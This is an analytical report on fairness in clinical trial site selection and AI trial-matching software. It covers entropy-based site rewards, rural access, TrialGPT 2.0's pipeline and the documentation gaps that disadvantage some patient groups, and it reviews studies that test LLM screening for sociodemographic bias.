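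Still, equal shares can be a sensible goal, since they make differences between groups easier to detect. *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* (Borza, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses equal shares to measure "coverage", meaning that every group is large enough to study. A 1,000-person sample that matched the US population would include only 18 people aged 85 or over. But using entropy to measure representativeness is a mistake, and other researchers may well make it. *PyTrial* (2023), a software package for trial research, uses racial entropy in its benchmark to measure the diversity of a site selection.

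The racial shares are uncertain. Srinivasa and colleagues take them from census figures for the investigator's ZIP code, but a large hospital draws patients from a much wider area, and two hospitals in one neighborhood can serve different people. In *All of Us*, a US research program that collects health data from volunteers, Borza and colleagues found that two Boston sites drew on similar ZIP code areas, but Black participants were overrepresented at one and underrepresented at the other, compared with the census. FRAMM also gives each site a single racial makeup and assumes that its participants match it.

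Even accurate figures for a site's patients wouldn't show who enrolls. *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies* (Zare, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 113 of 234 patients approached at a German hospital joined a study. Language barriers accounted for 20% of those who didn't join, and refusals for only 5%. The gains in both fair-ranking papers are therefore estimates based on where trials would open, not counts of who took part.

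Finally, neither reward includes distance or rurality. FRAMM has each site's coordinates, but its reward doesn't increase when it picks a site near people who have no other site nearby. Improving racial diversity doesn't reliably fix this. *Inequities in the Geographic Accessibility of COVID-19 Biomedical Therapeutic Trials* found that 76.0% of rural Americans lived more than an hour from the nearest COVID-19 treatment trial, as did 32.8% of White people but only 10.7% of Black people and 18.5% of Hispanic people. A sponsor who added sites near Black and Hispanic patients would often add them where trials were already close. Adding sites near American Indians and Alaska Natives, 56.3% of whom lived more than an hour away, would improve both racial diversity and geographic access, but the fair-ranking papers have no separate category for them.

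### Cullman and Flossmoor

An example in FRAMM shows how this works against a small town. Two of the 20 candidate sites for the multiple sclerosis trial were in Cullman, in northern Alabama, and Flossmoor, a Chicago suburb. Each enrolled 7 patients. FRAMM lists Cullman's population as 95.2% White and Flossmoor's as 42.5% White and 50.3% Black, so their entropies are 0.22 and 0.99, respectively.

FRAMM chose neither Cullman nor Flossmoor, but suppose the sponsor could add one of them as a sixth site. Adding Cullman would lower the entropy of the pooled participants from 1.362 to 1.303, while adding Flossmoor would lower it only to 1.344. The two sites would contribute equally to enrollment, so FRAMM's reward would be higher with Flossmoor for any λ above zero.

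The 20 candidates enrolled 227 patients in total, so moving one patient from the rejected sites to the chosen ones adds 2 ÷ 227, or 0.0088, to the enrollment utility. Flossmoor's advantage of 0.042 is therefore equivalent to about 5 patients at λ = 1 and 19 at λ = 4. At λ = 4, Cullman would have to enroll at least 26 patients to match Flossmoor, which enrolled 7, and none of the 20 candidates enrolled that many.

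Entropy tends to work against rural areas because rural America is Whiter than the country as a whole. But a clinic in a mostly Black farming county would raise entropy, as Flossmoor does relative to Cullman. Choosing Flossmoor may still be right, since Black patients also have good reason to want more trials. The reward, however, doesn't account for how far anyone in Cullman would have to travel.

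### Matching the patient population

The simplest change is to replace equal shares with the shares found among patients. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

**divergence = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + …**

Here *p* is a group's share of the trial and *q* is its share of people with the disease, so *p* ÷ *q* is the group's participation-to-prevalence ratio. Divergence is 0 when the trial matches the patient population exactly. If every *q* is one-sixth, divergence equals ln 6 minus entropy. Maximizing entropy therefore amounts to assuming that people with the disease are divided equally among the six groups.

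Suppose people with multiple sclerosis are 70% White, 14% Black, 10% Hispanic, 3% Asian, 2% mixed and 1% other. These shares are invented, but the rest of the table uses the paper's data.

| Selection | Participants | Entropy (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMM's five sites | 61 | 1.362 | 0.132 |
| FRAMM's five plus Flossmoor | 68 | 1.344 | 0.138 |
| FRAMM's five plus Cullman | 68 | 1.303 | 0.085 |
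| The five busiest sites | 86 | 1.144 | 0.038 |

Using divergence changes the ranking. Cullman becomes the better addition, and the five busiest sites come closest to the patient population, so matching that population would not reduce enrollment. For a disease that mostly affects Black patients, matching could reduce enrollment a lot. Cullman ranks higher only because FRAMM's selection has too few White patients for this population. If Cullman were mostly Black, it would look like a poor choice by this measure, however isolated it was.

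Two simulations suggest that sponsors could reduce divergence in practice. In *Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) simulated recruiting 10,000 people from nine US health systems. Their program moved recruitment effort between systems every quarter to bring the participants closer to the census. It reached a divergence of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for a fixed plan and 0.120 for the most representative system alone. The gain is small, but it shows that a mix of unrepresentative sites can be more representative than any one of them.

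The 2025 study of *All of Us* applied the method to 50 sites and 269,862 participants, and aimed for both representativeness (matching the census) and coverage (equal shares for each group). The two goals conflict because the US population isn't evenly divided among groups, but reallocating recruitment cut divergence from the census from 0.183 to 0.151 and divergence from equal shares from 1.045 to 0.956. The study used the makeup of people who had joined at each site, which is much better than using census data for a ZIP code. However, both simulations fix the total number of participants, so they can't show how much enrollment would fall if sites were chosen for representativeness. Some *All of Us* sites would also have had to recruit about ten times as many people as they did.

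*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers a method for sponsors who do not know the true makeup of the patient population, or who worry that a trial's sites could be untypical in one particular way. Researchers specify in advance the differences that concern them, which could include rurality, and the method chooses sites that limit the damage those differences could do in the worst case.

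### Requiring a minimum rural share

A more direct approach is to maximize enrollment subject to a minimum share of rural participants:

**rural participants ÷ all participants ≥ ρ**

Suppose Cullman is the only rural candidate for the multiple sclerosis trial and all of its patients are rural. The sponsor can forecast enrollment perfectly and sets ρ at 5%. The best selection replaces the fifth-busiest site, Fort Lauderdale, with Cullman. Enrollment falls 8%, from 86 to 79, and 8.9% of participants are rural.

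If the sponsor raises ρ to 10%, the trial can enroll at most 70 people, because Cullman still has only 7 patients. The sponsor would have to replace busy urban sites with slower ones, which does nothing for rural patients. Theodorou and colleagues reject minimum shares because such minimums act as caps on enrollment. They estimate that using caps to make Doctor2Vec's selection as diverse as FRAMM's would cut its enrollment by at least 18%. A minimum *number* of rural participants avoids the problem, because enrolling more urban patients doesn't make it harder to meet.

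### Maximizing drive-time coverage

The third alternative ignores enrollment and maximizes the number of patients who can reach a site. Planners have long used this method, called maximal covering, to place public facilities. *Location-Allocation Model to Improve the Distribution of COVID-19 Vaccine Centers* applies it in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Adapted to trials, it looks like this:

**maximize h₁ × y₁ + h₂ × y₂ + …, using at most K sites**

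Here *h* is the number of patients in an area, and *y* is 1 if any chosen site is within, say, 60 minutes of the area and 0 if none is. In an invented example, a sponsor can open two of these three sites:

| Site | Expected enrollment | Patients within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| City hospital A | 12 | 10,000 |
| City hospital B | 12 | The same 10,000 |
| Rural clinic | 3 | 1,000 others |

Maximizing enrollment means choosing the two hospitals, which enroll 24 participants. Maximizing coverage means choosing one hospital and the clinic, because the second hospital brings no new patients within reach. This choice raises coverage from 10,000 to 11,000 patients but cuts enrollment by 38%, to 15. If the sponsor can afford all three sites, it loses no participants, and the only added cost is opening the clinic.

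Finding the best selection from a long list of candidate sites can take too much computing. *How many suffice?*, a paper on choosing clinics for disease surveillance, uses a shortcut that adds one site at a time, picking whichever covers the most new people. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. But the standard method assumes that a site can serve an unlimited number of people, which isn't true of a rural clinic with one coordinator.

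Maximal covering would also choose Flossmoor over Cullman, because none of FRAMM's five sites is near Chicago and far more people live within an hour of Flossmoor. It would choose Cullman only if large cities already had sites, or if the sponsor gave rural patients extra weight. The weights can reflect race as well as location. In *Attendance of Underserved Populations at Field-Based Health Services Events*, researchers chose COVID-19 testing locations by minimizing the drive from places where many Latino people lived. Locations that did better on this measure had higher Latino turnout. Attending a testing event is much easier than joining a trial, but the study shows that one objective can include both ethnicity and distance.

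Recent trial-planning software can still omit patients' travel. A model that Zare and colleagues published in November 2026 weighs recruitment, cost, clinical interest and logistics across 24 hospitals, but its logistics concern laboratory samples.

### Does diversity have to cost enrollment?

Theodorou and colleagues argue that selecting for diversity lowers enrollment when the number of sites is fixed, because the sites with reliably high enrollment mostly serve White populations. This may be true of the sites in IQVIA's records, but it needn't hold for sites that sponsors haven't tried. *Decentralized community-integrated research sites drive higher randomization rates* reports on a trial for a neurodegenerative disease in which sites run by Care Access, a company that brings trials into communities, enrolled an average of 15.6 participants each, compared with 8.7 at other sites. This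 counts against the idea that community sites must recruit worse, but it is weak evidence that they recruit better, because Care Access produced the comparison and its sites may have had more staff or money.

Sponsors can choose to pursue diversity even when it costs more. *Strategies for enhancing participation of underrepresented patient populations in cancer clinical trials* reports interviews with companies that had a good record on diversity. One had set a US enrollment target and kept its US sites open until it met the target, so it enrolled more patients than planned and spent more. These companies also opened trials at the satellite hospitals of major cancer centers, not just the main campus. The satellites served more diverse patients, and the companies could use existing research networks.

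If the budget can't grow, though, recruiting a more diverse sample can weaken the trial itself. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) models a small pilot trial in which some kinds of participants are more expensive to recruit. It judges the pilot by how much patients eventually benefit, which depends on whether the results lead to a larger trial and then to adoption of the treatment. A representative sample can do worse by this standard because the same money buys fewer participants and less precise results. This is a better objection to diversity goals than delay alone, because underrepresented patients may themselves lose out. It applies most strongly to small trials with tight budgets and much less to a phase 3 trial with 106 sites, where a few rural clinics would use little of the budget.

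## How matching software decides who is a candidate

After a trial opens, matching software can influence which patients the trial's staff consider. One of the most thoroughly described systems is TrialGPT 2.0, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several partner organizations presented in September 2026. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains each step, including those where the system can drop a suitable trial before a clinician sees it.

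### From a note to a ranked list

TrialGPT 2.0 starts with one patient and looks for trials. The user enters a clinical note or summary. Each hospital or program also supplies a list of trials and a matching policy, which sets out preferences such as favoring trials of treatments over trials of scans. The software then works in four steps:

1. If the list has more than 1,500 trials, it makes a shortlist. It turns the note into search queries and runs each one through two search methods, one that matches words and one that matches meanings.
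2. An LLM (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) compares the note with each remaining trial's eligibility criteria and with the matching policy.
3. The LLM gives each trial a fit score from 0 to 100 and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It also lists the reasons for and against a match, and any missing facts.
4. The software labels trials that score above 90 "Highly Recommended", those from 80 to 90 "Possible Match" and the rest "Low Fit". It ranks them by fit and uses confidence only to break ties.

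A clinician then reviews the results and decides which trials to pursue.

To make the shortlist, the software combines the rankings from all the searches with a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

**trial's score = sum of 1 ÷ (k + rank) over all searches**

Here *k* is a constant that stops one high ranking from dominating. If *k* is 20, a trial that ranks 3rd in one search and 10th in another scores 1/23 + 1/30, or 0.077. A trial that ranks 1st in one search and doesn't appear in the other scores 1/21, or 0.048. At the University of Illinois Cancer Center, the software cut a list of 1,871 trials to 267 by default, so the LLM never assessed the other 86%. A short or vague note gives these searches less information to match against trials.

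### How well it works

Fang and colleagues first tested the system on 288 past cases from five settings.

| Setting | Cases | Average length of note | Trials on list | Basis of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to NIH's patient recruitment office | 19 | 22 words | 1,373 | Trials at NIH's own research hospital |
| Inquiries to a bile duct cancer foundation | 10 | 33 words | 649 | Disease and tumor markers |
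| University of Illinois tumor board | 15 | 194 words | 1,871 | Location |
| Community radiation program at UPMC, Pittsburgh | 144 | 987 words | 17 | Hand-picked radiation trials |
| Referrals to the National Cancer Institute | 100 | 325 words | 9 | One program's cancer trials |

In the best-known result, the top ten suggestions included at least one trial that clinicians would recommend in 91% of cases. This figure covers only 188 of the 288 cases because it excludes the National Cancer Institute. Of those 188, 144 came from UPMC, where the list had just 17 trials. If the system succeeded in every UPMC case, it could have failed in 17 of the other 44 and still reached 91%. Its success rate in the other settings could therefore be anywhere from about 61% to 100%.

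Clinicians also judged only trials that the system had rated Highly Recommended, so the 91% doesn't measure how many suitable trials it missed. A separate, more informative test used descriptions of 126 invented patients, each written by NIH investigators with a particular trial in mind. TrialGPT 2.0 put that trial in its top ten 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the original TrialGPT.

At the National Cancer Institute, two clinicians each reviewed all nine trials for 100 patients, with the software's help for half of them. The software cut their average decision time per patient from 130 seconds to 58, not counting the time they spent reading the patient's note. Their accuracy was about 94% with or without help. With help, they rated a clearly unsuitable trial as suitable only once, compared with 14 times without it. However, the paper's totals imply that they dismissed a suitable trial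 as clearly unsuitable four times with help and twice without. This kind of error can keep a patient out of a suitable trial, but the numbers are too small to show that the software made it more common.

The best evidence for the system comes from the University of Illinois tumor board, a group of specialists who meet to discuss difficult cases. From February to July 2026, staff and software searched separately for trials for 27 patients, and the board then chose from both lists. Of its 54 recommendations, 37 (69%) came from the software alone, 9 from staff alone and 8 from both. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. This is a large gain, but it comes from one hospital, and Fang and colleagues did not track whether anyone enrolled. More recommendations may not lead to more enrollment, since emails about matching trials made no clear difference to enrollment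 in the Dana-Farber experiment.

In three of the tumor board's cases, only the staff found suitable trials, because the software applied the criteria too literally. One patient's record showed earlier chemotherapy, which seemed to rule out a trial for untreated lung cancer. The clinicians realized that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumors for the spread of a different cancer, so the lung cancer was still effectively untreated.

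### The list of trials comes first

Location limits which trials a patient can match before the LLM compares any of them. A patient whose note goes to the UPMC program can match at most 17 trials, while the same note in Illinois could match any of 1,871 trials chosen by location. The software could assess every trial on both lists perfectly and still give the patient very different options. A trial that isn't on the list gets no score, so it doesn't appear even as a Low Fit, and the reviewing clinician can't tell that the system left it out.

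Fang and colleagues defend this approach because clinical teams generally consider a limited set of trials, not the whole registry. This is a fair point, since reviewing suggestions takes time. In Illinois the software suggested 339 trials for 27 patients, and the board recommended only 45 of them, although the patients seemed eligible for nearly all the rest. Adding hundreds of distant trials could make the useful suggestions harder to find.

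But a short list does the most harm where local trials are scarce, as at the rural sites in the Kansas study. Software limited to those sites' trials would report no match for most patients, even if a suitable trial were open two hours away. A regional list can also be centered on the wrong place. A patient who drives three hours north to a hospital may live closer to trials in a city to the south, but a list centered on the hospital would omit those trials.

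Computing power isn't the main obstacle to a wider search. TrialGPT 2.0 can search more than 25,000 active trials with US sites, and it averaged 22 seconds per patient in tests on the five settings' own lists. A hospital could therefore search nearby trials first and widen the search only when it finds nothing suitable. In Illinois, 6 of the 27 patients would have needed a second search.

The software could also show the doctor what each distant trial would involve. *From matching to facilitation* (2026) proposes that AI estimate the travel, flag insurance problems and prepare the referral before the oncologist decides whether to mention a trial to the patient. This is better than a fixed distance limit, because patients differ in how far they will travel. Dennis Gruenhagen, the Wyoming man who joined a trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, kept travelling hundreds of miles to it for about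 three years, and a 100-mile limit would have hidden it from him.

### Does having no training data prevent bias?

Fang and colleagues say they address bias by making TrialGPT 2.0 "zero-shot", meaning it needs no examples of past matches to learn from, and by testing it on a varied set of patients.

A model trained on a hospital's past enrollment could learn that rural patients seldom join trials and rank them lower, much as site-selection models can learn to avoid clinics that have not run trials before. TrialGPT 2.0 has no enrollment history to learn from, so it could not pick up the bias this way.

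However, GPT-4.1 learned from a huge amount of general text, which may contain its own biases. Local habits can also enter through the matching policy, because clinicians helped write it and the developers refined it using clinicians' feedback on other cases. If clinicians at one hospital tend to assume that patients who are frail or live far away won't cope with a trial, their policy could reflect that assumption.

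Testing on varied patients reveals bias only if researchers compare results between groups. The TrialGPT 2.0 paper describes the patients' ages and sexes but gives no results by race, income or rurality. Three of its five settings had fewer than 20 past cases, which would be too few for such a comparison anyway. The paper therefore provides no direct evidence on whether TrialGPT 2.0 is biased. Even if a model's matching doesn't depend on which group a patient belongs to, it can miss more patients in one group if their records contain less information.

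### The documentation gap

Suppose a trial has ten criteria, and two groups of patients meet all of them. For each criterion, the searchable record contains the necessary fact for 98% of patients in the first group and 90% in the second. If the software treats a missing fact as a failure, a patient passes only when all ten facts are present:

**share who pass = dⁿ**

Here *d* is the share of patients with any given fact on record, and *n* is the number of criteria. With 10 criteria, the result is 82% (0.98¹⁰) for the first group and 35% (0.90¹⁰) for the second. An 8-point difference in documentation becomes a 47-point difference in the share of patients flagged, although everyone in both groups is eligible. With 20 criteria, the shares would be 67% and 12%.

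This calculation assumes that missing facts are scattered at random. In practice they probably cluster, because a long-time patient at one clinic will have most facts on file and a new patient will lack many. If every record were either complete or empty, 98% and 90% would pass, and the gap would stay at 8 points. Real gaps should fall between these extremes.

In a study of asthma prediction by Juhn and colleagues, cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, 41% of children of lower socioeconomic status were missing relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters, such as requiring a recorded diagnosis, a medication or at least a year of history, to the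 records of nearly 12 million people. At Cedars-Sinai, a large medical center in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients.

The Cedars-Sinai data covers four million patients, so even a small difference would be statistically significant. Some of the filters also concerned age rather than completeness. In the *All of Us* volunteer program, most racial and ethnic groups followed a similar pattern. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how an institution collects its data.

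Some of the information a matcher needs is missing from almost everyone's records. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, checked which eligibility criteria they could look up in Mayo Clinic records for 364 people screened for five trials in Alzheimer's disease and dementia. Basic demographics were always available, but searches of the records found no usable cognitive or genetic test results in any of the five trials. A matcher that required those results would have rejected every patient. That would be a serious failure, but it would not be a bias between groups.

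If the less documented group were also less often eligible, the effect of eligibility could be mistaken for an effect of documentation. In breast cancer, that group doesn't seem to be less often eligible. *Therapeutic Clinical Trial Eligibility and Enrollment among Women with Breast Cancer* found that rural patients were 0.97 times as likely as urban patients to be eligible for a trial. The confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.30, so a sizable difference in either direction is still possible.

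### Tests that nobody ordered

A fact can be missing because nobody measured it. Many cancer trials require a particular mutation, and patients can't show they have it without a molecular test of the tumor. In *Molecular Testing Among Patients With Advanced Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Rhinehart, van Gelderen and colleagues (2026) found that only 35.9% of 8,259 rural Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, had such a test. Patients who were also on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, were tested less often, even after adjustment for other differences.

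These patients were diagnosed between 2014 and 2019, so testing is probably more common now. Many were also very ill, and 31% died within 60 days. But the paper cites earlier studies in which rural patients had 30% to 40% lower odds of testing than urban patients, so illness probably isn't the whole explanation.

Rural patients got fewer tests in some studies but not in all. *Biomarker Testing Disparities in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* found that they had lower odds of one common test but not of another, and that community cancer programs did less of both than academic ones. *Disparities in tissue-based biomarker testing among US Medicare beneficiaries with prostate cancer* found less testing among rural, Black and Hispanic patients. *Are There Socio‐Demographic Inequalities in the Utilisation of Tumour and ctDNA*, a review, includes one study in which rural patients were tested slightly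 more often (12.3%, compared with 11.5%). In another study it includes, 48.1% of white patients had their tumors sequenced, compared with 38.5% of Black patients.

A matching system can exclude untested patients from the start. In the Dana-Farber experiment, Mazor and colleagues included only people whose tumors the hospital had already sequenced, and 86% of them were white and 3% Black. No one else could trigger an email. The restriction was sensible for a tool that matched trials to tumor genetics, but better software couldn't have helped the excluded patients, because they needed a test first.

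### Reject, infer or ask

When a fact is missing from a patient's record, the developer has to decide whether the software should reject the patient, infer the fact from the rest of the record, or ask somebody. This choice is only possible if the software can distinguish "doesn't meet the criterion" from "unknown". *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) does this by instructing models to label each screening question as met, not met or insufficient information.

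Rejecting is simple, but it produces the 82% and 35% in the example. It also misreads medical records, which doctors write to treat patients, not to determine whether they qualify for a trial. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* gives the example of homelessness. A note that mentions it is good evidence that the patient is homeless, but if it isn't mentioned, the doctor may just not have asked.

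Missing information can also make a patient look more eligible. If a trial excludes people with heart failure and a patient's record doesn't mention the condition, software that treats missing information as a "no" will pass the patient. The software could therefore wrongly reject patients from a poorly documented group on inclusion criteria and wrongly pass them on exclusion criteria.

Inferring facts that a patient's record doesn't state keeps more patients in consideration, but some of the guesses will be wrong. An LLM might read that a patient gardens every day and conclude that they are fit enough for a trial. Such inferences are often reasonable, and people make them too. When they are wrong, some of the burden falls on the patients who turn out to be ineligible. About a quarter of patients who reach formal screening already fail it, according to studies cited in Kern's *TrialTriage,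 a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (2026), and for a rural patient a failed screening can mean a long and pointless drive.

In Kern's own system, TrialTriage, an LLM extracts seven facts from a patient's note, and fixed rules then classify the patient as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous for an early-stage (phase 1) trial in pancreatic cancer. If a fact is missing or unclear, the system emails the trial's investigator, reads the reply and classifies the patient again. It sends a reminder after 24 hours and hands the case over for manual review after 48 hours.

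TrialTriage classified all 90 test cases correctly, but this is weak evidence because three AI models, including the one TrialTriage uses, had invented the patients from the same seven criteria. At first, the rules accepted only the term "pancreatic adenocarcinoma". When some notes said "pancreatic cancer" instead, the system disagreed with the answer key in more than half of one batch, and Kern then changed the rules. Real notes from many clinics would vary much more than these invented ones.

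Kern tested the email step on only six ambiguous cases and played the investigator himself. Four became eligible after his replies, and two stayed ambiguous because he deliberately gave no useful information. The test shows that the mechanism works, but not whether busy staff would reply.

The table extends the ten-criterion example by assuming that inference or a reply fills in some of the missing facts. All the patients are eligible.

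| Policy | First group (98% documented) | Second group (90% documented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 82% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Infer or ask, filling 80% of gaps in both groups | 96% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Ask, filling 80% in the first group and 40% in the second | 96% | 54% | 1.8 |

Asking doctors for information missing from a record has a clear advantage over inferring it, because a reply can also show that a patient is ineligible. But asking works less well if the second group's doctors have no time to reply, and the clinics with the poorest records may well also have the fewest staff. Doctors also can't supply the result of a test that nobody has done. Someone has to order the test, and a sponsor that wants these patients could pay for it.

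CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) describes a system that flags missing facts for people to check. Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues tested it on 3,804 patients with advanced cancer. It is "neuro-symbolic", meaning that LLMs extract facts from the records while a fixed map of medical concepts and rules determines whether those facts satisfy the criteria. The system scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of matches that are correct, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4 when asked directly. (The lead author has a leadership role at Massive Bio, the company behind the system, according to the disclosures for ASCO's *Transforming oncology clinical trial matching through multi-agent AI*. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.)

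The system does not infer facts that a record leaves out, so it can miss eligible patients. Missing structured data caused 28% of its errors, often because a note implied that the patient was eligible without stating the necessary fact. CancerNetwork warns that this approach may amplify disparities that begin in the records, and attributes most of a 7-point F1 gap between white and Black patients to documentation, not to the model. The source of the gap affects how to fix it, but eligible patients whom the system misses lose the same opportunity in either case.

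If staff could normally obtain a missing fact during screening, TrialGPT 2.0 lowers its confidence and lists the gap for the reviewer, but doesn't automatically treat the patient as ineligible. Fang and colleagues tested this by deleting facts from patient summaries for 100 patient-trial pairs. Confidence fell much more when they deleted facts critical to the trial than when they deleted irrelevant ones. But they don't report what happened to the fit scores, which largely determine what a clinician sees. If a missing fact also lowered a trial's fit score from 92 to 88, the trial would drop out of the top category.

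The system is also least reliable on incomplete cases. At the National Cancer Institute, it agreed with clinicians on 93% of the clearly unsuitable trials and 87% of the suitable ones. It agreed on only 27 of 59 (46%) of the trials where the patient's eligibility could change, for example with more information. A group with less complete records will have more cases like these.

### Patients outside the hospital

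Software that searches a hospital's records can't find anyone who isn't in them. Patients treated elsewhere have to learn about a trial from their own doctor, their own search, or an advertisement.

Two of the settings in the TrialGPT 2.0 study show how matching could work without a hospital record. People phone NIH's patient recruitment office or contact the Cholangiocarcinoma Foundation, which helps people with bile duct cancer, and staff write down a few details for the software. But a 22-word note can't cover ten criteria, so for NIH's callers the system does only a rough first check. Only 29 of the cases behind the 91% figure came from these two settings, so it is very weak evidence of how well the system serves people who make contact this way.

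Callers are also unlikely to be typical patients. They have to know that the office or the foundation exists, and they need the time and confidence to call. People who speak little English or have never heard of clinical trials are less likely to call. The NIH office's list covers only trials at its own hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, far from most of the country.

Patients can also search for trials themselves. ClinicalTrials.gov is free and lets anyone search by disease and location, but its entries give eligibility criteria in medical language, and a patient may not know their exact cancer stage or mutation. General chatbots make searching easier but are not always reliable. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues gave two chatbots the descriptions of their 126 invented patients and asked for ten trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking included the intended trial 43% of the time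 and Gemini-3.5 Flash 21%. Newer models may do better, but most patients would provide less detail than these descriptions, which trial investigators wrote.

A patient searching online can consider trials across the whole country but may have few medical facts to enter, while a hospital system can have a detailed record but a short list of trials. A patient who can download their own record and give it to a search tool could have both advantages. This would most help people with good internet access and a well-documented history, so it could widen the gap in access even as it helps many rural patients.

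Targeted advertising can leave people out in the same way as site selection. In a made-up example, a sponsor has $15,000 for online ads, and each sign-up costs $50 in cities and $150 in rural counties. A system that maximizes sign-ups will spend everything in the cities and get 300. If the sponsor sets aside $6,000 for rural counties, it will get 180 urban and 40 rural sign-ups, or 220 in total. The first campaign has a lower cost per sign-up, the usual measure of success, but it reaches no rural patients. Even in the second campaign, few of the 40 rural patients will enroll if the trial has no site near them.

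## Whether AI screening treats patient groups differently

Screening software might score two patients with the same medical facts differently because one patient's record mentions that they are Black or homeless. Researchers check for this with an identity-swap test, in which they change only the stated identity in a patient description and see whether the model's answer changes. If it changes consistently, the stated identity must be the cause, since nothing else differs.

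These tests are cheap and need no real patients, but they detect only bias that comes from the label. Researchers also have to run the software on real records to find out whom it helps in practice.

### Changing only the label

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening*, published in the medical informatics journal JAMIA in April 2026, reports an identity-swap test based on the protocols of 58 phase 2 and phase 3 trials in US adults. For each protocol, the researchers created 15 patient descriptions, which physicians checked, and produced 34 versions of each. One version had no stated identity, and the other 33 had labels for gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, homelessness, unemployment or sexual orientation. Nine LLMs evaluated every version, giving 5,324,400 scores in total, or 20 per version from each model.

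The main score, from 1 to 5, measured how well the patient met the trial's eligibility criteria. Most labels changed the average score by no more than 0.05 from the unlabeled version. For example, "white male" raised it by 0.036 and "transgender woman" lowered it by 0.008. The researchers treated any change below 0.10 as trivial, and only homelessness exceeded that, lowering the average by 0.121.

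This is good evidence that current models don't score patients much lower because of their race when checking fixed criteria. But an average can hide large drops for a few patients. A drop of 0.12 could mean that one score in eight fell by a single point, which would seldom matter, or that 3% of scores fell from 5 to 1, which would wrongly rule out some eligible homeless patients. The average also covers nine models, and a hospital will probably use only one, which could be worse than the rest.

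### Why the question matters

The models also scored each patient on adherence (whether they would follow the trial's requirements), resources, trust and attitude, and the balance of risk and benefit. Homelessness lowered the adherence score by 0.595, about five times its effect on eligibility, and the resources score by 0.715, about six times. The effects on trust and attitude were smaller, and those on risk and benefit were negligible.

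A likely explanation is that eligibility criteria give the model a fixed standard, such as a minimum blood count. But a medical description rarely shows whether someone will keep appointments, so the model has to rely on whatever its training text associates with homeless people.

Identity-swap tests in other parts of medicine show a similar pattern. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that many US physicians use, on 100 emergency cases with 20 identity labels. Across labels, its advice was consistent on triage, tests and treatment but varied sharply on mental-health screening. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten LLMs gave 136,000 answers about patients with digestive problems. The odds that a model would recommend a mental-health assessment were 49% higher for a low-income patient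 than for the same patient without a label, and 63% higher for a homeless Black patient.

Trial screening can easily mix questions about eligibility with questions about adherence and resources. Many protocols let investigators exclude people they consider unlikely to comply, and a hospital using TrialGPT 2.0 could write a matching policy that favors patients who will probably complete follow-up. If a hospital averaged a model's scores for all three, the label "homeless" would lower a patient's combined score by 0.48, even though the patient meets the criteria just as well. That drop is four times the label's effect on the eligibility score alone.

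Older screening software was less exposed to this problem because it had less information about patients' lives. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* found that text in medical notes identified patients with social problems better than billing codes did. An LLM that reads the notes can therefore detect homelessness that a database query would miss. In the same study, adding race or gender to a sentence sometimes changed which social problems the models detected in it, so mentioning a patient's race or gender can affect how a model reads the record as well as how it scores the patient.

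Using the low adherence and resources scores to rank patients makes eligible homeless people less likely to enroll, even if the scores are accurate. A homeless person does have fewer resources and may well find it harder to attend every visit. A sponsor could reasonably argue that dropouts weaken a trial and that the model is only predicting them. But the prediction is based on homeless people in general, and the model has no other information about how reliable this patient is. Attendance also depends on what help the trial offers, since a patient with a paid ride and a phone may miss very few visits. Rejecting a rural clinic because of an accurate forecast that it will enroll three people is the same kind of bias.

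It would be better to use the resources score only after the software has decided who is eligible, to identify patients who need help with travel or housing. The hospital would then not use the score to exclude anyone.

### The missing rural patient

The trial-screening experiment did not include rural residence among its identity categories, so it provides no direct evidence on whether LLMs treat rural patients differently. A long drive is an obvious reason to expect missed visits, so a rural label might have effects similar to the homelessness label, with little effect on eligibility but a large effect on adherence and resources. This is a guess that has not been tested.

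Researchers could easily test whether AI trial screening treats rural patients differently by adding a sentence to the patient description saying that the patient lives on a farm 150 miles from the hospital. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* describes a similar test in which GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing care plans for 96 patient profiles that varied by place of residence, sex, age, income and education.

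A test that changes a patient's address to check for bias in eligibility scores would have to keep the list of trials the same. If a matcher searches for trials near the patient, a new address *should* change the results, and the test couldn't distinguish a correct response to distance from a biased judgment about eligibility. The test could also include a patient who lives as far away as the farm patient but in another city. The model would be reacting to distance if it lowered both patients' scores equally, and to rurality if it lowered only the farm patient's score.

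### When a model ranks trials

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies of medical language models detected demographic bias. But that count doesn't measure how large the bias was. The trial-screening experiment would also count as having found bias, although most of its labels barely affected eligibility.

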